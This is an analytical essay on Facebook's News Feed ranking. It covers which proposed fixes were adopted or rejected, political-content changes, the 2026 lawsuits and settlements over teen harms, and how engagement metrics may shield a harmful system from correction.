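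One of the emergency changes capped the weight on live video at 60, after it had gone as high as 600. An internal document had already attributed the "ultra-rapid virality" of several low-quality videos to the high weight. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* puts the company's demotions of harmful posts at 50 to 90 percent, so the cap's 90 percent cut to the highest live-video weight matched the most severe demotion. Facebook did not answer Merrill and Oremus's questions about the weighting, and the cap's effect on viewing or engagement is not public.

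### Political content from 2021 to 2025

In 2021 the company began to do for politics what Zuckerberg had declined to do for all posts. Stepanov and Gupta (2021), in *Political Content in Feeds*, announced tests that would show less politics to a small percentage of users in Canada, Brazil and Indonesia, and then in the United States. The first of them is the same Anna Stepanov who had recorded the April 2020 refusal. They gave users' complaints as the reason and promised to judge the tests by surveys. Facebook updated the post as the policy developed:

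| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| August 2021 | Less weight on predicted comments and shares for political posts, more on predicted negative feedback; tests extended to four more countries |
| May 2022 | Wider tests, after users in surveys reported seeing less content they did not value |
| July 2022 | Worldwide launch |
| April 2023 | More weight on surveys about what people find informative or worth their time |
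| September 2024 | Start of a setting that lets users choose more political content than the default |
| January 2025 | New approach to political content |
| May 2025 | Revised help page, on which users turn off the default to see less |

Political content fell from 6 percent of feed views around the 2020 election to less than 3 percent, according to documents that the Wall Street Journal obtained and Social Media Today summarised. For a while the company even stopped recommending political content altogether, but it later abandoned that approach, according to an excerpt of the Journal's report posted on Election Law Blog.

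The results were mixed. Views of publishers that Facebook rated as high quality fell more than views of outlets that users trusted less. Complaints about misinformation rose, and donations through Facebook's fundraising tool fell in the first half of 2022. Engagement did not increase, although Zuckerberg had hoped that a calmer feed would help usage grow again. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) found that algorithm changes reduced the visibility of news as a whole over that period.

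Reducing political content differs from reducing outrage, because a penalty on the subject demotes a report on a council budget as well as an insult. The change of August 2021 was better aimed, because it left political posts in the feed but reduced how much starting arguments raised their ranking. The two kinds of change ran at the same time, so the Journal's figures can't separate their effects.

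Meta reversed its approach in January 2025. The change shows in how its own page describes one setting. In September 2024 users could change the default to see more politics, but by May 2025 they had to turn it off to see less. Meta wrote that it was refining its approach "based on feedback" but gave no test results there. On 7 January, the day it announced the end of its fact-checking partnerships, Meta also told its ranking teams to stop penalising misinformation, according to Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading*, which relied on sources and an internal document. That ended a demotion that had been used alongside the score since long before the 2021 tests.

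### What decided whether a fix survived

The table lists the main proposals in order of date.

| Fix | Reported benefit | Reported cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no ranking (test, February 2018) | None | Less engagement, 50% more hidden posts, though higher revenue | No launch |
| Limits on deep reshares (April 2019) | Less inflammatory content where in use | Not public | Launch in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia |
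| Lower weights for some reactions (2019) | Less reward for toxic posts, by staff's estimate | None on record | No launch |
| No downstream MSI for civic and health posts | Less false content | Not public | Launch in spring 2020 |
| No downstream MSI for any post | Wider reach than the civic and health change | Possible loss of MSI | No broad launch (April 2020); tests allowed |
| Lower rank for manufactured virality | Fewer views of the source of 64% of page misinformation | No loss of logins or likes, by staff's estimate | Low priority after April 2020 |
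| Three levers in high-risk countries | Not public | Not public | Plan for a one-month test |
| No weight for the angry reaction | Less misinformation and graphic violence | No change in activity | Launch in autumn 2020 |
| Strong demotion of "bad for the world" posts | Fewer objectionable posts | Fewer sessions | Weaker version instead |
| Weak demotion of "bad for the world" posts | Smaller reduction | No fall in sessions or time spent | Approval by November 2020 |
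| More weight on news quality | More visibility for mainstream news | Unknown | Temporary, from November 2020 |
| Hidden like counts on Instagram | Less concern about likes | 1.0% of revenue, less engagement | Optional setting, May 2021 |
| Less weight on comments and shares for politics | Less content that users did not value | Less traffic for some publishers | Worldwide launch in July 2022; new approach in 2025 |

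Zuckerberg's condition of April 2020 suggests a general rule. Let *H* be the amount of harm and *M* the goal metric, with the subscript 0 for the feed without the fix and 1 for the feed with it. The company adopts the fix if

$$H_1<H_0\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{M_0-M_1}{M_0}\le\tau$$

where *τ* is the largest relative loss that managers will accept. Nobody outside the company knows *τ*, so almost any single decision can be made to fit. One can always suppose that a rejected fix cost too much. The rule fails only if the company rejects an effective fix that costs nothing, or accepts one that costs a lot.

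The two "bad for the world" experiments support the rule best, because the same team tried the same idea at two strengths and Facebook approved the version that did not affect sessions. The final cut to the angry reaction's weight also fits. The refusal to extend the downstream change can't count as separate confirmation, because the rule was derived from it. *M* has to stand for several figures, since MSI decided one case, sessions decided another, and revenue was at issue with Project Daisy. Short-run revenue was evidently not enough by itself, or Facebook might have switched off ranking in 2018.

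Facebook could usually adopt part of a fix instead of all or none of it. It limited one change to two topics and another to a few countries, and it made others weaker, temporary or optional. Each limit made the main figures fall less, but usually also reduced the benefit of the fix.

The rule does not explain several decisions well. In 2019, executives rejected giving different emotions different weights because they were wary of judging emotions, and no public document cites a loss of engagement as a reason. Whether the decision on manufactured virality fits the rule depends on whether one believes the staff's estimate of the benefit or Stone's account of the first results. The election measures went ahead with an unknown loss of engagement, so either *τ* rises in an emergency or the rule stops applying. The 2025 reversal was not a response to any test result that Meta has published.

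Political considerations explain some decisions better than engagement does. Before the 2020 election, employees developed a tool called "correct the record", which would have told people that they had interacted with false news. They also built a classifier for "hate bait", posts that break no rule but provoke many hateful comments. Roose and colleagues' sources said that policy executives vetoed the notification tool because it would mostly notify people who had shared stories from right-wing sites, and prevented the classifier from being used on Facebook pages because it would mainly affect right-wing publishers.

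Rosen disputed this. He said the notification tool had worked less well than hoped, and that the classifier could punish publishers for their followers' comments or let opponents sabotage a page by flooding it with abuse. The sabotage problem is real and would exist whichever party's pages suffered most. He also denied that either project was stopped because it reduced usage, and nobody has produced evidence that either was.

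A Facebook employee wrote in an internal memo that staff from Public Policy, the department that deals with governments, usually reviewed significant changes to the ranking. The company has denied holding back changes to the feed because of how they might affect a particular party. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin argue in *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash* that the company's own documents contradict this. If they are right, a fix could stay within the limit on MSI and sessions and still be blocked by an objection that no A/B test had measured.

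## Correction from outside: the leak, the courts and the 2026 settlement

The senators who questioned Facebook in 2021 could publicise Haugen's documents but could not order the company to change its apps. State attorneys general, who enforce consumer protection law, could sue, and a group of them did so in a federal court in California on 24 October 2023, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). They accused Meta of illegally collecting data on children under 13, of designing Facebook and Instagram in ways that drove excessive use, and of lying about the risks. School districts and individuals also sued, and discovery in those cases produced the records of Project Mercury, the study in which people gave up Facebook for a week.

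These suits were narrower than the public criticism. American law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the plaintiffs concentrated on product features, such as autoplay and endless scrolling, and on the company's own statements. None of the main cases was about whether the 2018 change to the News Feed had done harm.

A state can prove deception by comparing Meta's public statements with what its staff had written in internal research. It does not have to show that Instagram made anyone ill, whereas a young woman who sues over her own injuries has to persuade a jury that the apps contributed to them.

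### Two verdicts in March 2026

New Mexico also sued Meta for deception. In March 2026 a jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had misled users about how safe Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were for young people, and ordered it to pay $375 million in civil penalties (*Meta ordered to pay $25bn to New Mexico*, 2026). In August, after a second phase of the trial, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay another $567 million into a state fund for teenagers' mental health and to introduce protections for teenage users in New Mexico.

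In the same month as the Santa Fe verdict, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman identified in court papers as K.G.M. At her trial, Zuckerberg had to explain the targets for time spent on Instagram. TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, had settled with her beforehand. A Los Angeles judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Meta appealed in July, according to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

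The Los Angeles verdict comes closer than New Mexico's to a finding that the apps cause harm, but it covers one person. The jury decided what was more likely than not in K.G.M.'s case, based on evidence about her life. The verdict provides little evidence about the average teenager, and the surveys and deactivation studies are still inconclusive.

Even the full $6 million award was tiny for Meta, equal to about 16 minutes of its 2025 revenue. The threat came from the number of similar suits. K.G.M.'s was a "bellwether", a test case that helps both sides estimate what the rest are worth. News Anyway's *Meta Teen Social Media Settlement Brings Platform Overhaul and $17bn Penalty* (2026) reports more than 3,000 lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies. If 3,000 plaintiffs each won $6 million, the total would be $18 billion. Many would probably lose or receive less, but a company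 deciding whether to settle has to consider the possibility of a total that large.

### What Facebook said about hate speech

New Mexico's second case was more closely related to the feed. The state sued in 2021 over Cambridge Analytica, so the suit did not originate in Haugen's leak, but it also covered what Facebook had said about hate speech and misinformation. On 25 September 2026 a jury found 26 of 29 statements by the company and its leaders misleading. Some of them concerned whether Facebook profits from misinformation or hate speech, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta hit with $25-billion penalty for misleading Facebook users about data privacy* (2026).

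State law allows up to $5,000 for each violation, and the jury counted one violation for every person in a statement's audience. That produced more than 43 million violations. Common Dreams' *'Historic Day': New Mexico Judge Orders Meta to Pay $25 Billion* gives the maximum penalty as $219.5 billion, which implies

$$\frac{219.5\ \text{billion}}{5{,}000}\approx 43.9\ \text{million}$$

violations, or about 1.7 million people for each of the 26 statements. On 21 October Judge Francis Mathew wrote that the maximum was warranted but reduced the penalty to $25 billion, about $570 per violation. The state had asked for $35 billion to $40 billion, and Meta had proposed a cap of $3.45 billion.

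Meta plans to appeal. It says that it does not sell user data and that New Mexico never proved any consumer was misled. C.J. Mahoney, its chief legal officer, called the suit an attempt to impose "a tax on speech". A higher court may well find the sum excessive. The sum reflects how many people the statements reached, not how much damage hateful or false posts did.

### The August settlement

The attorneys general's trial opened in Oakland on 18 August 2026 with California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey as the first four states. Arturo Béjar, the former Meta safety engineer, testified that the company designed its products around how often and how long people used them, even at the expense of users' mental wellbeing (Fortune, 2026). He also said that young users had harmful experiences far more often than Meta admitted in public, according to WYSO's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion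 settlement in child safety trial* (2026).

Meta and the states had been negotiating for more than two years. Meta signed an agreement on 25 August, the day Mosseri testified and before Zuckerberg had taken the stand. The states announced it the next day, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved it within hours. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing.

News reports disagree about how many states settled and for how much. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists 51 attorneys general, from 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Some accounts give 52 attorneys general and $18 billion because they include Texas, which reached a separate deal. New Mexico had its own cases. Florida stayed out because its attorney general thought the terms too weak.

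The 51 will receive up to $17.1 billion over ten years. About $12 billion of this is guaranteed, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). The other $5 billion or so is due only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap agree to similar restrictions and comparable payments.

Meta pays more when its competitors join the framework, but it would also benefit from their joining. If a teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram opens TikTok instead, Meta loses her attention and she may be no better off. If every app has the same limit, she has fewer places to go. Mahoney said the framework's success depended on the other platforms following Meta's lead.

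The guaranteed part averages about $1.2 billion a year, or 0.6 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, told NPR it was "not exactly pocket change, but it's hardly a body blow". The agreement did reduce profit in the third quarter of 2026, when Meta recorded roughly $10 billion in legal expenses for it. Operating income fell 37 percent from a year earlier to $13 billion, though revenue reached $64 billion.

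### Which terms reach the ranking

The settlement also changes how Facebook and Instagram work for users under 18. The table separates terms that replace the ranking from those that limit how teenagers use it or for how long.

| Term for users under 18 | Default or option | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Two hours a day on both apps together | Default that only a parent can lift | None; less exposure for heavy users |
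| No access from midnight to 6 a.m. | Default that only a parent can lift | None; no exposure at night |
| No push notifications at night or in school hours, with a few exceptions | Default | None; fewer prompts to return |
| Hidden counts of likes and reactions | Default | None directly |
| No filters that imitate cosmetic surgery | Ban | None |
| Autoplay switched off | Option for teenager or parent | None; each video needs a tap |
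| Non-personalised, chronological feed | Option for teenager or parent | Full replacement, for those who choose it |

Teenagers will not get the non-personalised feed automatically, though some coverage left this unclear. California's attorney general calls it "an option", and the privacy group EPIC says parents can also require it for their children. Everyone else under 18 keeps a personalised feed, and none of the terms in the attorney general's summary specifies what Meta's algorithms should predict or how much weight they should give a comment.

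Meta had resisted a stricter approach the previous November, when it asked a federal court to block California's restrictions on personalised feeds in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025). The suit suggests that Meta cares a good deal about keeping personalised ranking as the normal experience, although a company can object to a law on principle and still accept a similar term in a settlement, especially if the term leaves the choice to users.

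The time limit does affect Meta's incentives, even though it leaves the ranking alone. If a teenager would spend *T* minutes a day on the two apps without a limit, the time Meta actually gets is

$$R=\min(T,\,120)$$

The limit removes Meta's reward for keeping the heaviest users online longer, but keeps it for everyone else. If a ranking change would keep one boy online for 200 minutes a day instead of 150, Meta gains nothing, because the limit holds him to 120 either way. If the same change would raise his sister's time from 40 minutes to 60, Meta still gains 20 minutes. Instagram's internal aim for 2026 was an average of 46 minutes a day, so the typical user is probably well below the limit. If the other platforms sign on, the limit falls to one hour and the night block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., which would affect many more people.

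Hiding like counts could influence what teenagers post, because their classmates no longer see how many likes a photo gets. A lawsuit has now made this the default. The company's own researchers had tentatively recommended the same change, known as Project Daisy, six years earlier.

It is uncertain whether a chronological feed would be better for teenagers. The 2020 election experiment with chronological feeds had mixed results for adults, and nobody ran it on 15-year-olds worried about their bodies. A chronological feed should at least stop showing a girl more diet tips because she lingered on one, but she would still see the same posts from her friends and the accounts she follows.

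### Features that few people switch on

The trial produced useful evidence about optional protections. In December 2021, Instagram launched "Take a Break", a reminder to close the app after a set time. In a blog post at the launch, Mosseri estimated that more than 90 percent of teenagers who turned it on in early tests had kept it on. Meta also promoted the figure around a congressional hearing that month.

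Questioned by Jason Slothouber, a lawyer for Colorado, Mosseri acknowledged that use of Take a Break among teenagers was in the low single digits until Instagram made the feature a default (The Jerusalem Post (2026)). TNW's *Adam Mosseri testified that Instagram’s Take a Break feature helped less* gives a figure of 1.8 percent. AFP's account, in Nukta's *Instagram chief admits touting teen safety tools while concealing low usage rates*, reports initial rates as low as 1 percent for the safety tools he was asked about, including Quiet Mode.

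Both numbers can be accurate. The 90 percent is a share of those who had already chosen the reminder. If 1.8 percent of teenagers chose it and nine in ten of them kept it, the share of all teenagers who had it was

$$0.018\times 0.90\approx 0.016$$

or 1.6 percent. In a school with 1,000 Instagram users, that would be 16 of them. The slide about "one in three teen girls" had the same kind of problem, since its figure also described a selected group. There the missing context made Instagram look worse, and here it made Instagram look better.

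Mosseri objected to the lawyers' emphasis on the tool's low usage, according to the Associated Press (2026). "Most teens didn't want it," he told the court, adding that Instagram had gone ahead anyway. Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026) reports that he also said fewer teens had taken it up than he had hoped. He has a point, because a company can't be blamed simply for offering a tool that teenagers don't want. It is harder to defend publicising the 90 percent figure without the low uptake, since parents and members of Congress would naturally have taken it to mean that the tool was working.

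Teenagers' low use of Take a Break suggests that the settlement's defaults will have more effect than its options. The two-hour limit applies unless a parent lifts it, but somebody has to choose the non-personalised feed. If teenagers choose that feed about as often as they chose Take a Break, more than 98 percent of them will keep the ranked one. The share could be lower, because teenagers may like a non-personalised feed better than a reminder to stop, and some parents will require it.

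### Critics and defenders

Gonzalez Rogers wrote that the agreement would provide money and, more importantly, "change conduct". The Oregon Department of Justice went further in *Attorney General Dan Rayfield Announces Landmark Settlement* (2026), saying that Meta must rebuild core parts of both apps around young users' safety. Mick Tobin of the Young People's Alliance, an advocacy group, told Bansal and Hendrix that young people had been demanding these protections for years, including the option to turn off algorithmic feeds.

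The Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) takes the opposite view. Katharina Kopp, the group's deputy director, argues that Meta sells young people's attention to advertisers, so a design that captures their attention is doing what the business intends. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, pointed out that the settlement does not address infinite scroll. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law criticised it for relying on parents when the default algorithms are designed to keep children on the apps.

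Kopp is mostly right about the ranking. For a teenager who uses Instagram for an hour after school and never opens the settings, the same kinds of prediction will order the same posts. But a cap on hours does affect the business she describes, because it limits the attention Meta can collect and sell. Rayfield's description fits the time limits much better than the feed.

Clay Calvert observed in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (2026) that settlements are compromises and seldom satisfy advocacy groups. A jury might have awarded the states more, or nothing. Engstrom thought some of the changes would have been hard to obtain through legislation, and a verdict followed by appeals would have delayed any change. Most of the settlement's requirements last ten years, but the time limit and the night block last five unless other platforms also accept them.

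Enforcement relies on an independent auditor, whom Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general must both approve. The auditor can examine raw data, internal documents and systems, interview staff, and report concerns directly to the states. Neither Haugen's readers nor most academics have had this access. Meta must draw up a plan to correct any material weakness the auditor identifies, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. The auditor checks compliance with the settlement's terms, so a ranking that makes teenagers unhappy within their two hours could pass the audit.

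The public may learn little from it either. Jeff Allen, co-founder of the Integrity Institute, welcomed an independent check on Meta's claims but noted that the states will apparently have to treat the audit reports as confidential. Parents would then not see the figures.

### Reasons to study harm less

Exposure can also discourage research. Suppose two companies tell the public that their apps are safe for teenagers. One has surveyed its users and found that a tenth of them had a bad experience in the past week, while the other has never asked. A state can easily sue the first for deception, because the survey contradicts the claim. The second may be doing more harm, but no document proves that it knew.

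Béjar described something similar when he told the Oakland jury that Meta took a "don't ask, don't tell" approach to children under 13. Federal privacy law imposes duties on a general-audience service when it knows that a user is under 13, so a company has a reason not to find out. Meta's rules bar these children, but some sign up with a false birth date.

The leak probably strengthened this kind of caution at Meta, as the data analyst's testimony in Tennessee suggests, but the caution began earlier. Meta had stopped Project Mercury after a pilot in 2020, the year before Haugen copied her documents.

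If Meta keeps a study secret rather than not running it at all, its staff can still use the results to fix a product, as they did when they found that people disliked getting angry reactions. Opponents in a lawsuit can also obtain the study through discovery years later, unless it is covered by a legal protection such as attorney-client privilege, which lets a company withhold confidential exchanges with its lawyers. At the hearing where she approved the settlement, Gonzalez Rogers raised concerns about how Meta was handling privilege (Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*).

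Parts of the settlement encourage more research. It sets up an independent foundation to study teenagers' wellbeing, whose work would not need a Meta manager's permission to continue. Within a year, Meta must also be able to tell children under 13, teenagers and adults apart with specified levels of accuracy. In exchange, the attorneys general gave up their child-privacy claims over the data Meta needs to build its model for detecting under-13s, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture*. That release benefits Meta, but it also removes a legal reason for the company to avoid learning its users' ages.

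The settlement did not end the suits by individuals and school districts. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, predicted in August that Meta would fail to "stop the bleeding" from them. Meta later settled with the two teenagers due to be plaintiffs in the next Los Angeles trial, first S.J. and then, on 30 October, K.D.B., an 18-year-old from Mississippi who blamed Instagram and Facebook for mental health problems and disordered eating (The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026)). A spokesperson said the company stood by its record and would continue to defend itself in court.

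Settling also keeps executives off the witness stand and internal documents out of public view, as The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) points out. Zuckerberg and Mosseri had been expected to testify in the Los Angeles case. Snap, the last defendant, settled on 2 November, two days before opening statements.

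## How a success metric can protect a system from correction

Facebook noticed within three months that the 2018 ranking was reducing its daily users in India, and within nine months it had a different strategy for 11 countries. The company took more than two and a half years to stop giving points for angry reactions. One possible reason for the difference in speed is shielding, in which a good reading on a success metric makes evidence of harm less likely to lead to a change.

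### What counts as shielding

Suppose two restaurants each get ten complaints of food poisoning. One is half empty, and its owner inspects the kitchen the next morning. The other is full every night, and its owner assumes the food must be fine. The complaints are the same, and only the sales differ. If *H* is the actual harm, *E* the evidence of it, *M* the reading on the metric and *C* a correction, shielding means that

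$$\Pr(C\mid H,E,M\text{ good})<\Pr(C\mid H,E,M\text{ bad})$$

A strong success metric sometimes justifies leaving a system unchanged. A restaurant's full tables are some evidence that people like the food, and a company may reasonably accept a small harm for a large benefit. Protecting the system is a mistake when the metric is poor evidence about the harm, as full tables are about an illness that starts the next day, and the benefits the metric represents do not outweigh that harm.

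Shielding is different from Goodhart's law, which people often use to explain Facebook's trouble. *Embedded Agency* (2019) traces the law to the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern is likely to break down once someone tries to use it for control. Keith Hoskin later reworded the idea and Marilyn Strathern popularised it, according to a short history in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025). The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. If the restaurant owner pays his cooks by the plate and they start undercooking the chicken, that is an example of Goodhart's law, and shielding happens when he then ignores the complaints because sales are up.

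A Goodhart problem can occur without shielding, and shielding can occur without a Goodhart problem. If a restaurant owner pays cooks by the plate, notices raw chicken on the first evening and changes their pay, the restaurant has had a Goodhart problem, but the metric hasn't shielded it from correction. Shielding can still occur in a restaurant that never paid by the plate if the owner dismisses complaints because the restaurant is full.

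*Embedded Agency* lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, and the 2018 score was vulnerable to at least two of them. "Regressional" Goodhart occurs even when the metric is only imperfectly correlated with the goal, because choosing the posts with the most comments partly selects for whatever else makes people comment. "Adversarial" Goodhart occurs when people exploit the metric for their own aims, as the Polish parties told Facebook's researchers they felt they had to.

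The damage this does depends on the gap between the metric and the goal. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call Goodhart's law "weak" when pushing the metric further merely stops helping the goal and "strong" when it harms the goal. They prove that the strong version becomes more likely when very large gaps are fairly common. Facebook's scores ran from a few hundred for an average post to a billion for a few posts, and such extreme values should worry an engineer. But nobody has published how far those posts' scores exceeded their value to users, so we can't tell from the proof which version applied.

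Shielding requires neither dishonesty nor greed, since the owner of the full restaurant may sincerely believe that his food is safe. If he knew the chicken was making people ill, he would be concealing harm by hiding the complaints from the health inspector, or choosing profit by continuing to serve it because longer cooking would cost too much.

The argument that Facebook's metrics shielded its ranking has four premises:

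1. The metric leaves out some of the harm a change does.
2. Part of the metric's rise comes from whatever causes that harm.
3. Managers judge fixes by the same metric.
4. Evidence of the harm arrives later than the metric and is less precise.

If all four premises are true, a harmful change looks good at launch, a fix looks like a loss, and the evidence for the fix looks too weak to justify that loss. The change will then tend to persist, though a manager can still approve a fix that lowers the metric. The premises also depend on each other. For example, if the metric did not measure the harm but also did not rise with its cause, a fix would not change the metric, and managers would have little reason to refuse it.

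### Longer visits and unhappier users

A metric can leave out harm and rise because of it, even when the company sincerely wants its users to be happy. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a company to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps or may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away.

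Their model gives each user two selves. The reflective self thinks ahead and decides whether to visit the platform. The impulsive self reacts to the post on the screen, and whenever a post appeals to it, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Three quantities describe the content:

- *v̄* is the average value of a post to the reflective self, while that self still wants more.
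- *q* is the probability, after each post, that the reflective self still wants more.
- *p* is the probability that a post appeals to the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

A fourth quantity, *W*, is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time one post takes.

A visit has two phases. In the first, the reflective self still enjoys the posts. This phase lasts 1/(1−*q*) posts on average, and each is worth *v̄* − *W* more than doing something else. Then the reflective self has had enough, but the user keeps scrolling for as long as each post appeals to the impulsive self. That adds *p*/(1−*p*) posts on average, each of which wastes *W*. The expected benefit *S* and the expected number of posts *T* are therefore

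$$E[S]=\frac{\bar v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p},\qquad E[T]=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}$$

as long as the benefit is positive. If it would be negative, the reflective self stays away and both are zero.

The table works this out for invented values, with *v̄* = 1.5 and *W* = 1.

| Content | *p* | *q* | Posts per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.90 | 10 | 5 |
| Somewhat moreish | 0.5 | 0.90 | 11 | 4 |
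| Very moreish | 0.8 | 0.90 | 14 | 1 |
| Too moreish | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| More lasting interest | 0 | 0.93 | 14 | 7 |

If visits lengthen from 10 posts to 14, the company can't tell from that alone whether the benefit has risen from 5 to 7 or fallen from 5 to 1. An A/B test would accurately show the same increase in both cases, and the company would be wrong to treat that increase as a measure of happiness.

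In the model, a bad change shows up in the figures very late, which weakens the usual reply that it will show up eventually because unhappy users leave. An employee made that reply in Facebook's own training video. With these values, visits are longest at *p* = 5/6, when the user reads 15 posts and gets no benefit at all. Just beyond that point she stops coming, so the company sees engagement rise until she quits and gets no warning. Engagement also doesn't measure harm to people who don't use Facebook, such as the nurses at the clinic in Ana's rumour.

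The model shows what is possible but doesn't establish that Facebook's feed worked this way. It measures engagement by the length of visits, while MSI counted comments and reshares. It also assumes that what people want on reflection is what they truly want, although people sometimes plan to spend an evening on something worthy and are later glad they didn't. More tempting posts may also be better. If the average value of a post rises with moreishness, so that *v̄* = 1.5 + 0.4*p*, the benefit rises from 5 to 6 at *p* = 0.5 before it starts to fall.

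In the model, if users differ in how much they get from a visit, a feed that is only more moreish should drive some of them away. Yet in Facebook's August 2018 tests, the number of daily users mostly improved. This counts against the idea that the new ranking only tempted people, though the model leaves out notifications and friends waiting for a reply, both of which can bring people back to a feed they don't enjoy.

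### Where the gains came from

Some evidence that harm and engagement had a common source is older than MSI. In 2017, Facebook set up a task force to find out whether maximising engagement contributed to political polarisation. *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (Hao, 2021) reports that the task force found a correlation and concluded that reducing polarisation would reduce engagement. According to an internal presentation from 2016, Facebook's own recommendation tools accounted for 64 percent of all joins to extremist groups, and each of those joins would also have counted as a success for the tools.

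An essay on the website of Surge AI, a company that sells human ratings of AI systems, makes a stronger claim. The writer, who implies having worked at Facebook, says data scientists there regularly found that the experiments that raised MSI the most also boosted low-quality content the most. If that is right, choosing the experiment with the largest MSI gain each time would have selected for low-quality content. But the essay gives no figures, and it recommends the company's own service.

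Reducing harm does not always reduce engagement, and the angry reaction is the best example. When Facebook stopped counting it in ranking, the company found less misinformation and no loss of activity, so almost none of the engagement in that case depended on what caused the harm. The meaningful social interactions (MSI) total also included congratulations on new babies, which nobody wanted to remove. The overlap between engagement and harm therefore differs from one fix to another. It was probably largest for comments and reshares, which supplied most of the points. For those, the company's tests would have shown a real drop in engagement, whether or not the lost comments were worth having.

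### One test for every model

Krishna Gade, who managed engineering for the News Feed from 2016 to 2018, told Hao that teams ran an A/B test of each new model and discarded it if it reduced likes, comments and shares too much. They tested models for catching content that broke the rules the same way as models for ranking posts. Teams could therefore discard a model for finding hate speech because people had been commenting on the posts it caught.

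Using one test was practical. By the middle of 2016, engineers had trained more than a million models on the company's internal platform. Nobody could have studied the social effects of each one for six months, but engineers could sort them in days using an engagement threshold. Haugen thought this reliance on metrics had replaced judgement. "The metrics make the decision," she told senators, according to Euronews (2021).

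A limit on lost engagement is also defensible, because a feed that drives people to another app does them no good, and the next app may be worse. Meta says no single metric is decisive, and the leaked documents partly support this. The list that Cameron and colleagues published includes an experiment with demoting troll-like comments, a launch that raised civic posts people would find worth their time, and a note on how to measure the "collateral damage" of demotions.

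The same list contains evidence that staff revised the metric as well as the ranking. They tested changes to MSI with a survey about individual comments, planned new definitions for 2020, and asked whether a sticker should count for less. This is the most serious objection to the idea that a success metric protects a system from correction. If staff can show that certain comments have no value and remove them from the score, a fix that reduces those comments no longer counts as a loss. But each revision needed its own evidence and took time. In April 2020, the proposal to remove downstream MSI from all posts still had to avoid a "material" loss on the then-current metric.

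### What a survey can detect

Comments are easier to measure than moods, and a standard calculation shows by how much. With two groups of *n* people, the smallest difference that a test will usually find, in standard deviations, is

$$\delta=(1.96+0.84)\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

The 1.96 keeps false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80 percent chance of finding a true difference of that size. A survey with 2,000 people in each group can detect a difference as small as 0.09 standard deviations. An A/B test that counts comments for ten million people in each group can detect one of about 0.001.

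The best available comparison is the effect of leaving Facebook altogether. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) found that six weeks away improved mood by 0.060 standard deviations compared with one week away. The survey with 2,000 people in each group would miss an effect of that size slightly more than half the time.

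Changing the ranking probably affects mood less than giving up the whole app. If the effect is a tenth as large, or 0.006, a reliable test needs

$$n=2\left(\frac{2.80}{0.006}\right)^2\approx 436{,}000$$

people in each group. With only 2,000 in each, the survey would correctly report harm about 4 percent of the time, and nearly 2 percent of the time it would report a significant benefit. A manager who got such a result could honestly say that the survey had found no harm. An average effect of 0.006 is tiny, but some users may be affected much more, and Facebook has more than two billion of them.

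The evidence also took years to arrive, whereas a product team has its figures for comments within days. Allcott and colleagues did their fieldwork in autumn 2020 and published the results as a working paper in April 2025.

Facebook could have narrowed this gap, so the imprecision was partly its choice. It surveyed more than 50,000 Instagram users about social comparison for a 2021 report, and it can ask millions of people a question at little cost. Even a larger sample could mislead, though, because the people who answer may differ from those who don't. The Surge AI essay recounts how engineers deliberately made a ranking worse and saw satisfaction in user surveys go up.

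Classifiers can count false content across the whole feed almost as fast as comments can be counted, so the gap in precision, which is large for mood and political hostility, is much smaller for misinformation. This may help explain why Facebook removed downstream MSI for civic and health posts, where tests could count false content, but took longer to act on the complaints from Peretti and the Polish parties, who could offer only their own experience.

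### Other explanations

Haugen gave the Senate a simpler explanation in October 2021. She said the company's leaders knew how to make Facebook and Instagram safer but had "put their astronomical profits before people" (Rev transcript, *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen Testifies*). If she was right, leaders would refuse any fix that cost much revenue, however good the evidence of harm, and would stop protecting a metric once it stopped bringing in money.

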